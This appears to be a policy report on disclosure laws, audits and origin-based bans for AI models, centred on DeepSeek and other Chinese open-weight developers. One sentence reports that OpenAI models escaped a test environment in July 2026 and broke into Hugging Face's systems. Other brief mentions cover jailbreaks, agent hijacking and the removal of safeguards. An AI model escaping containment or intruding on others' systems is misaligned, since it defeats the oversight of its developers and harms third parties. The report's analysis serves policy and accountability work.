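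The same month, six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) signed a White House accord, but no Chinese developer did. The accord included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. The pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. NPR also found that evaluators have no uniform rules, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits.

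### Testing a model without permission

Researchers who test a closed model, unlike those who download open weights, need the company to tolerate their work. Its terms of service may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, and an audit that sends thousands of scripted prompts can look like an attempt to train another model on the model's outputs. A researcher trying to report a flaw may lose their account or face a lawsuit.

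In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Losing an account can end a project even if nobody sues.

American law gives researchers only partial protection. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not cover tests for bias or memorised text. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on bias and other AI harms from the law against bypassing digital locks.

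Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect researchers and auditors who follow accepted practices. This protection needs some conditions, because otherwise a criminal who broke a model's safeguards could claim it by calling the work research.

### Britain's Huawei inspection centre

Britain has years of experience inspecting a Chinese company's confidential technology. In 2010, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Its security-cleared staff examined the products Huawei supplied to British telecoms networks and could read the source code. Huawei owned and paid for the centre. From 2014, a board chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official oversaw its work, and outside accountants checked each year that it operated independently of Huawei's headquarters.

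The oversight board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance that the long-term risks of using Huawei's equipment in Britain were manageable. Inspectors had found serious weaknesses in how Huawei wrote and maintained its software. One release of a product contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four versions. With so many copies, engineers could easily fix a flaw in one and miss it in another. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the defects came from Chinese state interference.

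The inspectors also could not be sure that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's software build process was not reliably repeatable. Zingg and colleagues describe a similar problem in confirming that a model's published data produced its weights. Huawei could have fixed its problem with established software methods, but the only comparable method for language models has worked on a model about a thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V4. Even if inspectors knew they had the right weights, they could not read them as they read Huawei's code.

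A government might also find it hard to get the same cooperation from an AI developer. Huawei accepted inspection because it wanted to sell equipment to British carriers. DeepSeek earns nothing when a British company downloads its weights and runs them itself, so a threat to block those downloads would give it little reason to open its records.

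## What does the law make developers disclose?

Britain could inspect Huawei's source code because Huawei agreed to it. Several governments have since adopted laws that require AI developers to publish information or give it to officials. The European Union's AI Act covers the widest range of models. American state safety laws mostly apply to large companies with very large models. Under China's rules, officials see much that the public never sees.

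The table lists the main duties as of early December 2026. Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Law | Trigger | What, and to whom | Maximum penalty | Foreign open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Training summary to the public; documentation to regulators and business customers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Covered, with fewer duties if the licence is open |
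| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate others | Risk information and serious incidents to the AI Office | The same | Covered in full |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | Safety framework and release reports to the public; incidents to the state | $1 million per violation | Covered if they meet the thresholds |
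| California's AB 2013 | Offering generative AI to Californians | Training-data summary to the public | None in the law itself | Covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Safety framework to the public; incidents to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Covered if they meet the thresholds |
| China's generative AI measures | Offering a public service in mainland China | Security assessment and algorithm details to regulators | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | Covered only if they offer such a service |
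| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations for safety duties; sales or users for a local representative | Safety results to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Covered if they meet the thresholds |

None of these laws requires a developer to publish the training data itself.

### The EU's rules for every general-purpose model

A general-purpose model is one that can do many kinds of tasks and be built into many products, as can every chatbot model discussed so far. According to European Commission guidance, the AI Act's rules apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

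The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text of the main duties. A provider has to:

1. write technical documentation about the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to regulators on request;
2. give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits;
3. adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rights holders who refuse to allow data mining;
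4. publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence does not have to supply technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. The exemption applies only if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider makes public the weights and basic facts about the model's architecture and use. It does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

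A downloadable model does not always qualify for the exemption from full documentation. Webster (2026) reports in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot and Alibaba now seek a share of revenue from outside companies that host their models. A licence that charges some users is hard to call free, so the two companies may have to provide full documentation for those models.

The exemption makes most sense if developers who publish weights also tend to disclose information about their models. The evidence that they do is mixed. In Stanford CRFM's 2025 transparency index, the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average in every broad area. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta, whose open models are among the most popular, all finished in the bottom half.

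### What a training summary contains

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, published a template for the training data summary in July 2025. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page form in three parts. The first identifies the provider, the model and the broad types of data. The second lists data sources, including public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and text generated by other models. The third covers copyright holders' opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

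Under the EU AI Office's template, providers must list the websites they scraped most heavily, up to the top 10% by volume for a large company. They have to disclose less about licensed data, as Slaughter and May's *Just in time EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training* points out. They report the amount of text only in wide bands, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

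The provider has to publish the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the model's launch in the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models launched before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and they can leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too hard to retrieve. DeepSeek-R1 gets this extra time, but DeepSeek-V4 does not.

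Few companies complied quickly. Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries until 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template came out. The Commission could not yet issue fines. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reports that Hugging Face had published detailed templates, while the leading commercial developers offered only broad descriptions.

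Outsiders could check parts of a completed form. A newspaper, for example, could look for its own site in the list. If the site was missing but the model reproduced long passages from the newspaper's articles, or gave a suspiciously high probability to a marker planted in them, the newspaper would have grounds for a complaint. This would not prove that the summary was false, because the site might fall outside the top 10%, or the developer might have found the articles elsewhere. The size bands are even harder to test, since a developer that used 11 trillion tokens would tick the same box as one that used 100 trillion.

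Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* reports that the Commission will not audit the contents of the summaries itself but can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. A false summary could therefore go unnoticed unless someone with inside knowledge or good technical evidence came forward.

### When a model counts as a systemic risk

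The amended Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, places four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce risks that could affect the EU as a whole, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

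The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Outsiders can estimate the figure with a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token, which in many large models are a small fraction of the total. Predicting a token takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about four more per active weight for each token, to work out how to adjust the weight.

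For a model with 40 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, the result is:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴

That is 28% below the EU threshold. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model is closer. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Training on exactly 32 trillion tokens would take about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would cross the threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, so it could have crossed it.

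This calculation also leaves out everything after pretraining. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data counts too. Later training for Cursor's Composer 2 took roughly three times as much compute as pretraining. At that ratio, the total for the 40-billion-parameter model above would reach 2.9 × 10²⁵, nearly three times the threshold.

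Anyone can find the number of active parameters in an open-weight model's published files, but outsiders must rely on the developer for the number of training tokens and the amount of later training. For a closed model, outsiders often know none of these figures. The Commission may not know them at first either. Technical documentation must include training compute, but a developer that believes its open-source model is below the threshold does not have to write that documentation, so the Commission would have to ask for the figure.

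The Act's systemic-risk threshold measures training compute, which is sometimes confused with model size. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, claims that leading Chinese models with at least 70 billion weights must meet the systemic-risk duties, but the Act contains no such rule. A model that used 70 billion weights for every token would need 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.26 × 10²⁵ to train on 30 trillion, which is above it.

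Compute is also an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is, since distillation can make a model more capable with little compute. The Commission can therefore designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, based on criteria such as its measured capabilities and number of users. This is probably more reliable for a model such as DeepSeek-V4, because testers can measure what it can do in a cyberattack even though they can't count the operations used to train it.

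### Representatives and the Code of Practice

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market, according to Better Regulation's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models*. The representative answers questions from regulators. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

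GDPRLocal's *Article 54* notes that open-source models need no representative unless they pose systemic risk. The compute estimate for DeepSeek-V4 therefore affects whether DeepSeek needs a representative in Europe, as well as how much testing it must do. The company does not need a representative if the model is open source and below the threshold, and the Commission does not designate it.

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which has separate chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta are not on the list. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

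A company can refuse to sign the Code without breaching the Act, but it then has to show the Commission that it meets the same duties in another way, and it may do so in private. Whether a company has signed is therefore better evidence of how it deals with EU regulators than of whether it complies. Huxiu's article is about a different voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, but none of the main Chinese model developers had.

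### The Commission's first demands for information

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It says it will normally try informal talks first.

The European Commission's *Article 101* limits fines to 3% of a provider's annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher only for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a small developer can be fined more relative to its size. A provider can be fined for ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, even if its model has no faults.

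The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI). Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, which conflicts with Borak's report.

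One set of requests covered safety, security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined the informal talks. Together, the two sets probably went to more than 30 companies. Mondaq gives that figure for the second set alone, but Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, put the safety group at about 10 and the copyright and data group at about 20 (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*).

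The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the European Commission's *Article 91* says that the provider of a general-purpose model, or its representative, "shall supply the information requested". By contrast, a company can decline to answer a simple request about some finished AI systems.

On 1 September, the Commission would not say who had received its requests for information or where they were based, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen confirmed in October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China, but TVN24's report does not name the Chinese companies. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.ai received a request, what they answered, or whether the Commission considers them compliant.

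xAI's position is also unclear. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission is investigating xAI's sister company X over sexualised images made with xAI's Grok. However, the Commission opened that case under a separate law on online platforms. No model provider appears to have faced a fine or public finding against it under the AI Act between the August requests and early December.

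The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, did not weaken these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, but it did not postpone the duties of DeepSeek and OpenAI. The official text marks no change to the articles on providers' duties, information requests or fines.

The AI Office may have too few people to follow up. Its AI safety unit has about 40 staff, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

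The Act also generally exempts testing that takes place before a model's release. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Uuk's summary places this incident in a "murky area" because of the exemption. A company might therefore have to give the Commission a detailed report on a released model but much less information about a more dangerous one it has not released.

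Outside companies that build on AI models can supply some of the missing evidence. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them complain about a model's provider. For example, a European company that builds on a closed model could report missing documentation. It couldn't do so for an open-source model that is exempt from the documentation requirement, but it could still report a missing summary of the training data.

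### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including training done after pretraining. That threshold is ten times the EU's. When these developers release a new model, they must publish a short report that lists the model's intended uses and restrictions.

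Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, when they consider a risk too high and how they protect their model weights from theft. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In their release reports, these developers must summarise the results of their risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

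SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models that only their staff use. The law would therefore cover some activity before release that the EU rules may miss. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, including for false statements about its risks or failure to follow its own framework.

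SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies or open-weight models, but its thresholds probably exclude many of them. On the estimate above, the compute used to train the larger DeepSeek-V4 model was about a tenth of the law's threshold, unless DeepSeek did a great deal of later training.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that made it similar to California's SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office within the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

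A second California law, AB 2013, covers far more developers because it has no threshold for compute or revenue. Since January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians, free or paid, has had to publish a summary of its training data. The summary must cover twelve subjects, including where the data came from, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law doesn't set a penalty, so the state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair business practices to enforce it.

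*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) finds that OpenAI's and Google's summaries, which were among the first, were vague.

Google published a single brief statement for products as different as Search, YouTube and Gemini. It at least acknowledged that its training data might include copyrighted material and consumer information, but a statement that a developer "may" use such material is almost impossible to refute. The paper concludes that none of the disclosures it examined is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

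xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets and would offer competitors a roadmap to how it trains its models, and that compelled disclosure violates its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument is stronger against a detailed list of sources than against the kind of summary that OpenAI and Google published, which would be of little use to a competitor. A court that accepted such vague summaries as sufficient would weaken xAI's objection, but it would also leave the law with little practical effect.

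### A possible federal law

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers in general to publish safety or training information. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting enforcement of state AI laws. According to Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap*, the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' AI policies. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 and AB 2013 remain binding unless a court or Congress overrides them.

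The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, could change what developers must disclose. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Democrat Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill. The new version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. It would require companies to report more safety incidents, and would impose disclosure and audit rules on companies that use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

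Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Trahan would then have to reintroduce hers in a House with a Democratic majority. The draft therefore places no duty on anyone now, though Congress might adopt its requirements next year.

### Subpoenas under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already compel a company to produce documents and testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive business practices, without showing that a model exceeds a compute threshold. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios later reported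 that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC can subpoena records that no disclosure law covers, such as an internal warning that contradicts a public promise. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to order it to comply. But the agency usually keeps what it receives confidential unless it brings a case. Receiving a subpoena doesn't mean that a company broke the law.

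Subpoenas and lawsuits both work better against companies with American offices than against foreign ones, although the FTC's powers extend to some foreign conduct that harms Americans. The agency also has an easier case when a company has made a specific promise. If a developer advertises that it tests whether each of its models can help with biological weapons, investigators can compare that claim with its records. They have fewer claims to check when a developer publishes nothing.

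### What Chinese officials see

China's main rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider whose service could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For EU Businesses Using China-Based AI Services* notes that most of these rules bind providers and place few duties on businesses that only use a service.

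When officials inspect a provider, it must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, how people labelled the data and how the algorithm works. Under technical guidance from 2024, companies should check at least 4,000 randomly chosen training items by hand, and at least 96% of those should be acceptable. The public lists of registered services give little more than the name of the service, the company and the date.

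The Chinese government may hold a description of DeepSeek's training data that no foreign regulator has seen. Its review of the service would not necessarily reassure a foreign customer, because much of the review concerns politically or legally prohibited content, and a service can pass while its model remains easy to jailbreak. The rules also apply to services, not model weights, so a company in Germany that downloads Qwen gets no copy of the assessment.

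Chinese legal scholars are debating whether open weights need separate rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would register basic open-source technology with regulators. More advanced technology would need a security assessment and be subject to export controls. Developers would generally withhold core technology that affects national security or release it only under strict limits.

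Another scholar, Huang Li, wants the government to bar the release of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the proposal could already cover GLM-5.3, which can write working attacks on browser components.

China also has reasons not to tighten its rules. Government bodies, banks and the armed forces can run open-weight models offline on sensitive data, and outside developers help improve the models. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use the largest models dangerously. Webster adds that officials may expect American companies, whose models are several months ahead, to encounter any serious danger first. The officials could be wrong if the danger came from something specific to open weights, such as how easily users can remove safeguards.

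The tiered system had not become law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August, although the commerce ministry had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Even if China adopts the system, the security assessments would go to officials. The only sign to foreign users that a model had passed would be its release, and they would not learn what the test had covered.

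### South Korea's local representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. The Act requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to assess and reduce the models' risks and send the results to the science ministry. A foreign AI company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has total annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), annual AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won, or an average of at least 1 million daily users in Korea.

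The representative submits the company's safety results and deals with the ministry on its behalf. A company that fails to appoint one faces a fine of up to 30 million won, though the government has promised a grace period of at least a year. The fine is too small to influence a large developer, so the duty mainly serves to give officials a named person to contact.

Korea's three tests, which are based on revenue and daily users, suit apps and paid services. A company whose open-weight model is popular in Korea could still fall below all three, because people who run the model themselves bring it no revenue and don't add to its count of daily users. The EU avoids this problem by applying its basic duties as soon as a provider places a model on the market, but it exempts many open-source providers from appointing a representative.

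### Can readers test a safety framework?

A safety framework is a company's own statement of which dangers it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a set risk threshold. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish one. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code must send the AI Office a full framework and a report on each covered model, but they need to publish only summaries, and only where this helps manage the risks.

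*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment, quotes OpenAI's framework, in which the company promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each category of dangerous ability and its reasons for releasing a model. Readers can check whether those items appear, although OpenAI may redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property or safety. The company also promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", but it decides for itself what is sufficient, so no public evidence could show that a safeguard falls short of that standard.

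Outsiders could check a statement such as "the model refused at least 95% of these 500 requests" by repeating the test, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's benchmark scores. They would need the requests, the scoring rules and the same version of the model. For a closed model, they would also need to know whether the service had changed since the developer ran its tests.

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, but under SB 53 a large developer must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. *Silent Revision* (2026) aims to measure changes that developers do not disclose. Regulators and customers can spot such changes more easily by keeping dated copies of the frameworks, which costs almost nothing.

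The public cannot check most claims about what happens inside a company, but a regulator with access to the company's records sometimes can. These checks are more useful under SB 53, because a large developer that breaks its own framework now risks a penalty. But the company still chooses most of the thresholds in that framework. It takes much less risk by promising "appropriate" measures than by promising to stop at a stated test score, because breaking the vaguer promise is harder to prove.

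## Should governments ban or restrict models by origin?

A government that cannot find out enough about a model can restrict it based on who developed it or where. Such a rule doesn't require the developer's records or a test of the model, so it still works where disclosure laws and evaluations fail. But it can shut out a harmless model while letting in a dangerous one. In the most prominent example, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies in July 2026 to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they already had.

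### The law behind the DeepSeek order

DHS used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to a 2017 directive that barred agencies from using products made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company. The law created a council of officials from several agencies to look for risks in the technology the government buys. An order takes four steps:

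1. The council investigates a supplier and recommends that agencies stop buying its products, remove them, or both. It does not publish the recommendation.
2. The council notifies the supplier, which normally has 30 days to respond.
3. Three officials decide separately whether to issue an order: the homeland security secretary for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for defence systems, and the director of national intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt, change or reject the recommendation.
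4. The supplier can appeal to a federal court in Washington within 60 days of learning of the order.

The law applies to American suppliers as well as Chinese and other foreign ones. The first order, in September 2025, excluded the Swiss software company Acronis from intelligence agencies. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, later used another section of the law against Anthropic, which had refused a contract term the department wanted. A federal appeals court upheld that decision on 25 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). A month earlier, a court in California had ruled against the department under a different statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary".

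The appeals court held that a supply-chain risk does not require hostile intent, so an exclusion under this law is weak evidence that a supplier is malicious. The court also accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access or alter the model afterwards. The government could use the same reasoning to defend an order that covers self-hosted DeepSeek models, which DeepSeek cannot access or alter either.

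### What the order requires

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order on 24 July 2026, and it took effect immediately. DHS did not make it public until 19 October, the day before it appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes its two main instructions. Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from purchasing, including from approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove those products from their systems, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

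An agency can ask for an exemption, a partial waiver or more time. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that the agency must name the product, explain why it needs the exception and describe other ways to reduce the risk. It could argue, for example, that removal would disrupt critical work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, then approves or rejects the request in writing. Agencies had 60 days to apply after the order was issued. Counted from 24 July, that deadline fell on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Agencies may well have received the order directly, but a supplier who first read it in October was probably too late to ask an agency to apply. The secretary must review the order every year.

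Government contractors must also check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least every three months, according to Mayer Brown (2026). If an order could affect their supply chain, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied a banned product or used one in their government work. They must report any such product within three business days of identifying it, including products from subcontractors, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

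A consultancy that uses a self-hosted DeepSeek model to prepare a study for the Department of Agriculture would therefore have to report it, even though the department never uses the model itself. The consultancy could still use DeepSeek for private customers, because these orders are supposed to apply only to federal work.

The inquiry required by the federal contract clause covers only information that contractors already possess and does not have to include an audit. If a software supplier had built its product on DeepSeek without disclosing it, as Cursor did with Kimi, a contractor could inquire honestly and find nothing.

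Defence and intelligence systems have separate orders, which define the banned products differently and appear without reasons in a spreadsheet on SAM.gov. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) finds the civilian order broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek implementations. A third-party tool on a civilian agency's network may therefore fall under a stricter order than the same tool on a defence network, although other laws also restrict what defence and intelligence agencies can use. One of these laws, passed in December 2025, targeted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

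### What counts as built on DeepSeek?

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" clearly covers products that call DeepSeek's API or run its weights on an American server. It very probably also covers R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity retrained in 2025 to remove political censorship.

Other cases are harder. CTGT's model learned from the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, so DeepSeek contributed to its development, but CTGT did not simply alter DeepSeek's weights. Read very literally, the phrase could even include a payroll program whose author used a DeepSeek coding assistant, although the program contains no part of the model.

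If a ban on DeepSeek were read to cover only DeepSeek's own models, a supplier could still offer a distilled model that keeps much of their behaviour. Reading the ban to cover distilled models too would require agencies to know which models were distilled from DeepSeek, and outsiders usually cannot test this because comparing weights does not reveal distillation.

Rules that favour domestic models have the same difficulty. In early 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft contract clause that defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" (GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026)). That definition is hard to apply to Cursor's Composer 2, because an American company did most of the training but started from Chinese weights. A customer worried about hidden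 behaviour would care about the base model, and one worried about who receives its data would care about the host.

### Do the reasons apply to a self-hosted model?

DHS said DeepSeek presents "multiple threat vectors". CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of these are specific to China, while others could also apply to American models. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* adds the risk of inaccurate, biased or harmful output. The table groups the reasons by subject.

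| Stated reason | Concerns | Does it apply to a self-hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek stores user data on servers in China | App and API | No |
| Chinese law gives the state wide access to companies' infrastructure | App and API | Not as a reason about user data, because DeepSeek receives none |
| Opening an account reveals personal details and may allow tracking | App and API | No |
| Prompts may carry sensitive government information to China | App and API | No, unless the model can reach the internet and someone has trained it to send data out |
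| DeepSeek's iPhone app has critical security flaws | App | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Weights and the files packaged with them | Yes |
| The models may give inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | Both | Yes, as with every language model |

The five reasons about data and the app largely disappear when an agency runs the model on an isolated server, leaving only the last two. DHS supports its warning about vulnerabilities in the models partly with research on the iPhone app, but a flaw in the app is not evidence of a flaw in the weights. CAISI's 2025 finding that agents built on DeepSeek models were unusually easy to hijack is more relevant, though newer models may do better.

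The published reasons strongly support keeping DeepSeek's app off government devices, but they offer much weaker support for removing every copy of its weights. The council's recommendation is not public, so officials may have better evidence. A complete ban is also simpler to enforce, because nobody has to check how each tool runs the model.

The order also covers only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. If the main problem is what Chinese law can compel a company to do, that problem applies equally to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Yet a civilian agency could replace DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi without breaching the order.

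### Lists, bills and the House recommendations

The United States also has other ways to act against Chinese developers. On 8 June 2026, the Department of War added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies, according to Holland & Knight (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes the list as mainly a disclosure measure that may lead other agencies to act. Starting at the end of June 2026, a related law bars the department from contracting directly with listed companies. A year later, it also bars the department from buying their products through third parties. The law could eventually make Alibaba's Qwen models harder to use in defence work, but it does not stop private companies from downloading them.

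The Commerce Department's Entity List has even less effect on users. It restricts exports such as advanced chips to listed companies, but Americans can still use those companies' products. Z.ai is on the list, and anyone in the United States can download its GLM models. DeepSeek was not on the list in June 2026. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that summarised a Reuters report, a government committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the department had not published the decision.

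A Senate bill would ban DeepSeek from executive agencies by statute, so a later secretary could not undo the ban. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, the ban covers the DeepSeek application and any successor application or service from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or a company it owns. That definition fits the data collection argument for a ban, but it probably does not cover model weights that an agency runs itself, which would make the bill narrower than the DHS order. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January 2027.

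Several states had already imposed similar limits. In February 2025, New York banned DeepSeek's app from state-managed devices and networks, and Virginia became the third state to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

The House investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor ended with twelve recommendations, which bind nobody unless Congress or an agency adopts them. They come under five headings in the report published by the House Committee on Homeland Security:

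- build an American alternative;
- know which models are running;
- share information about threats and strengthen defences;
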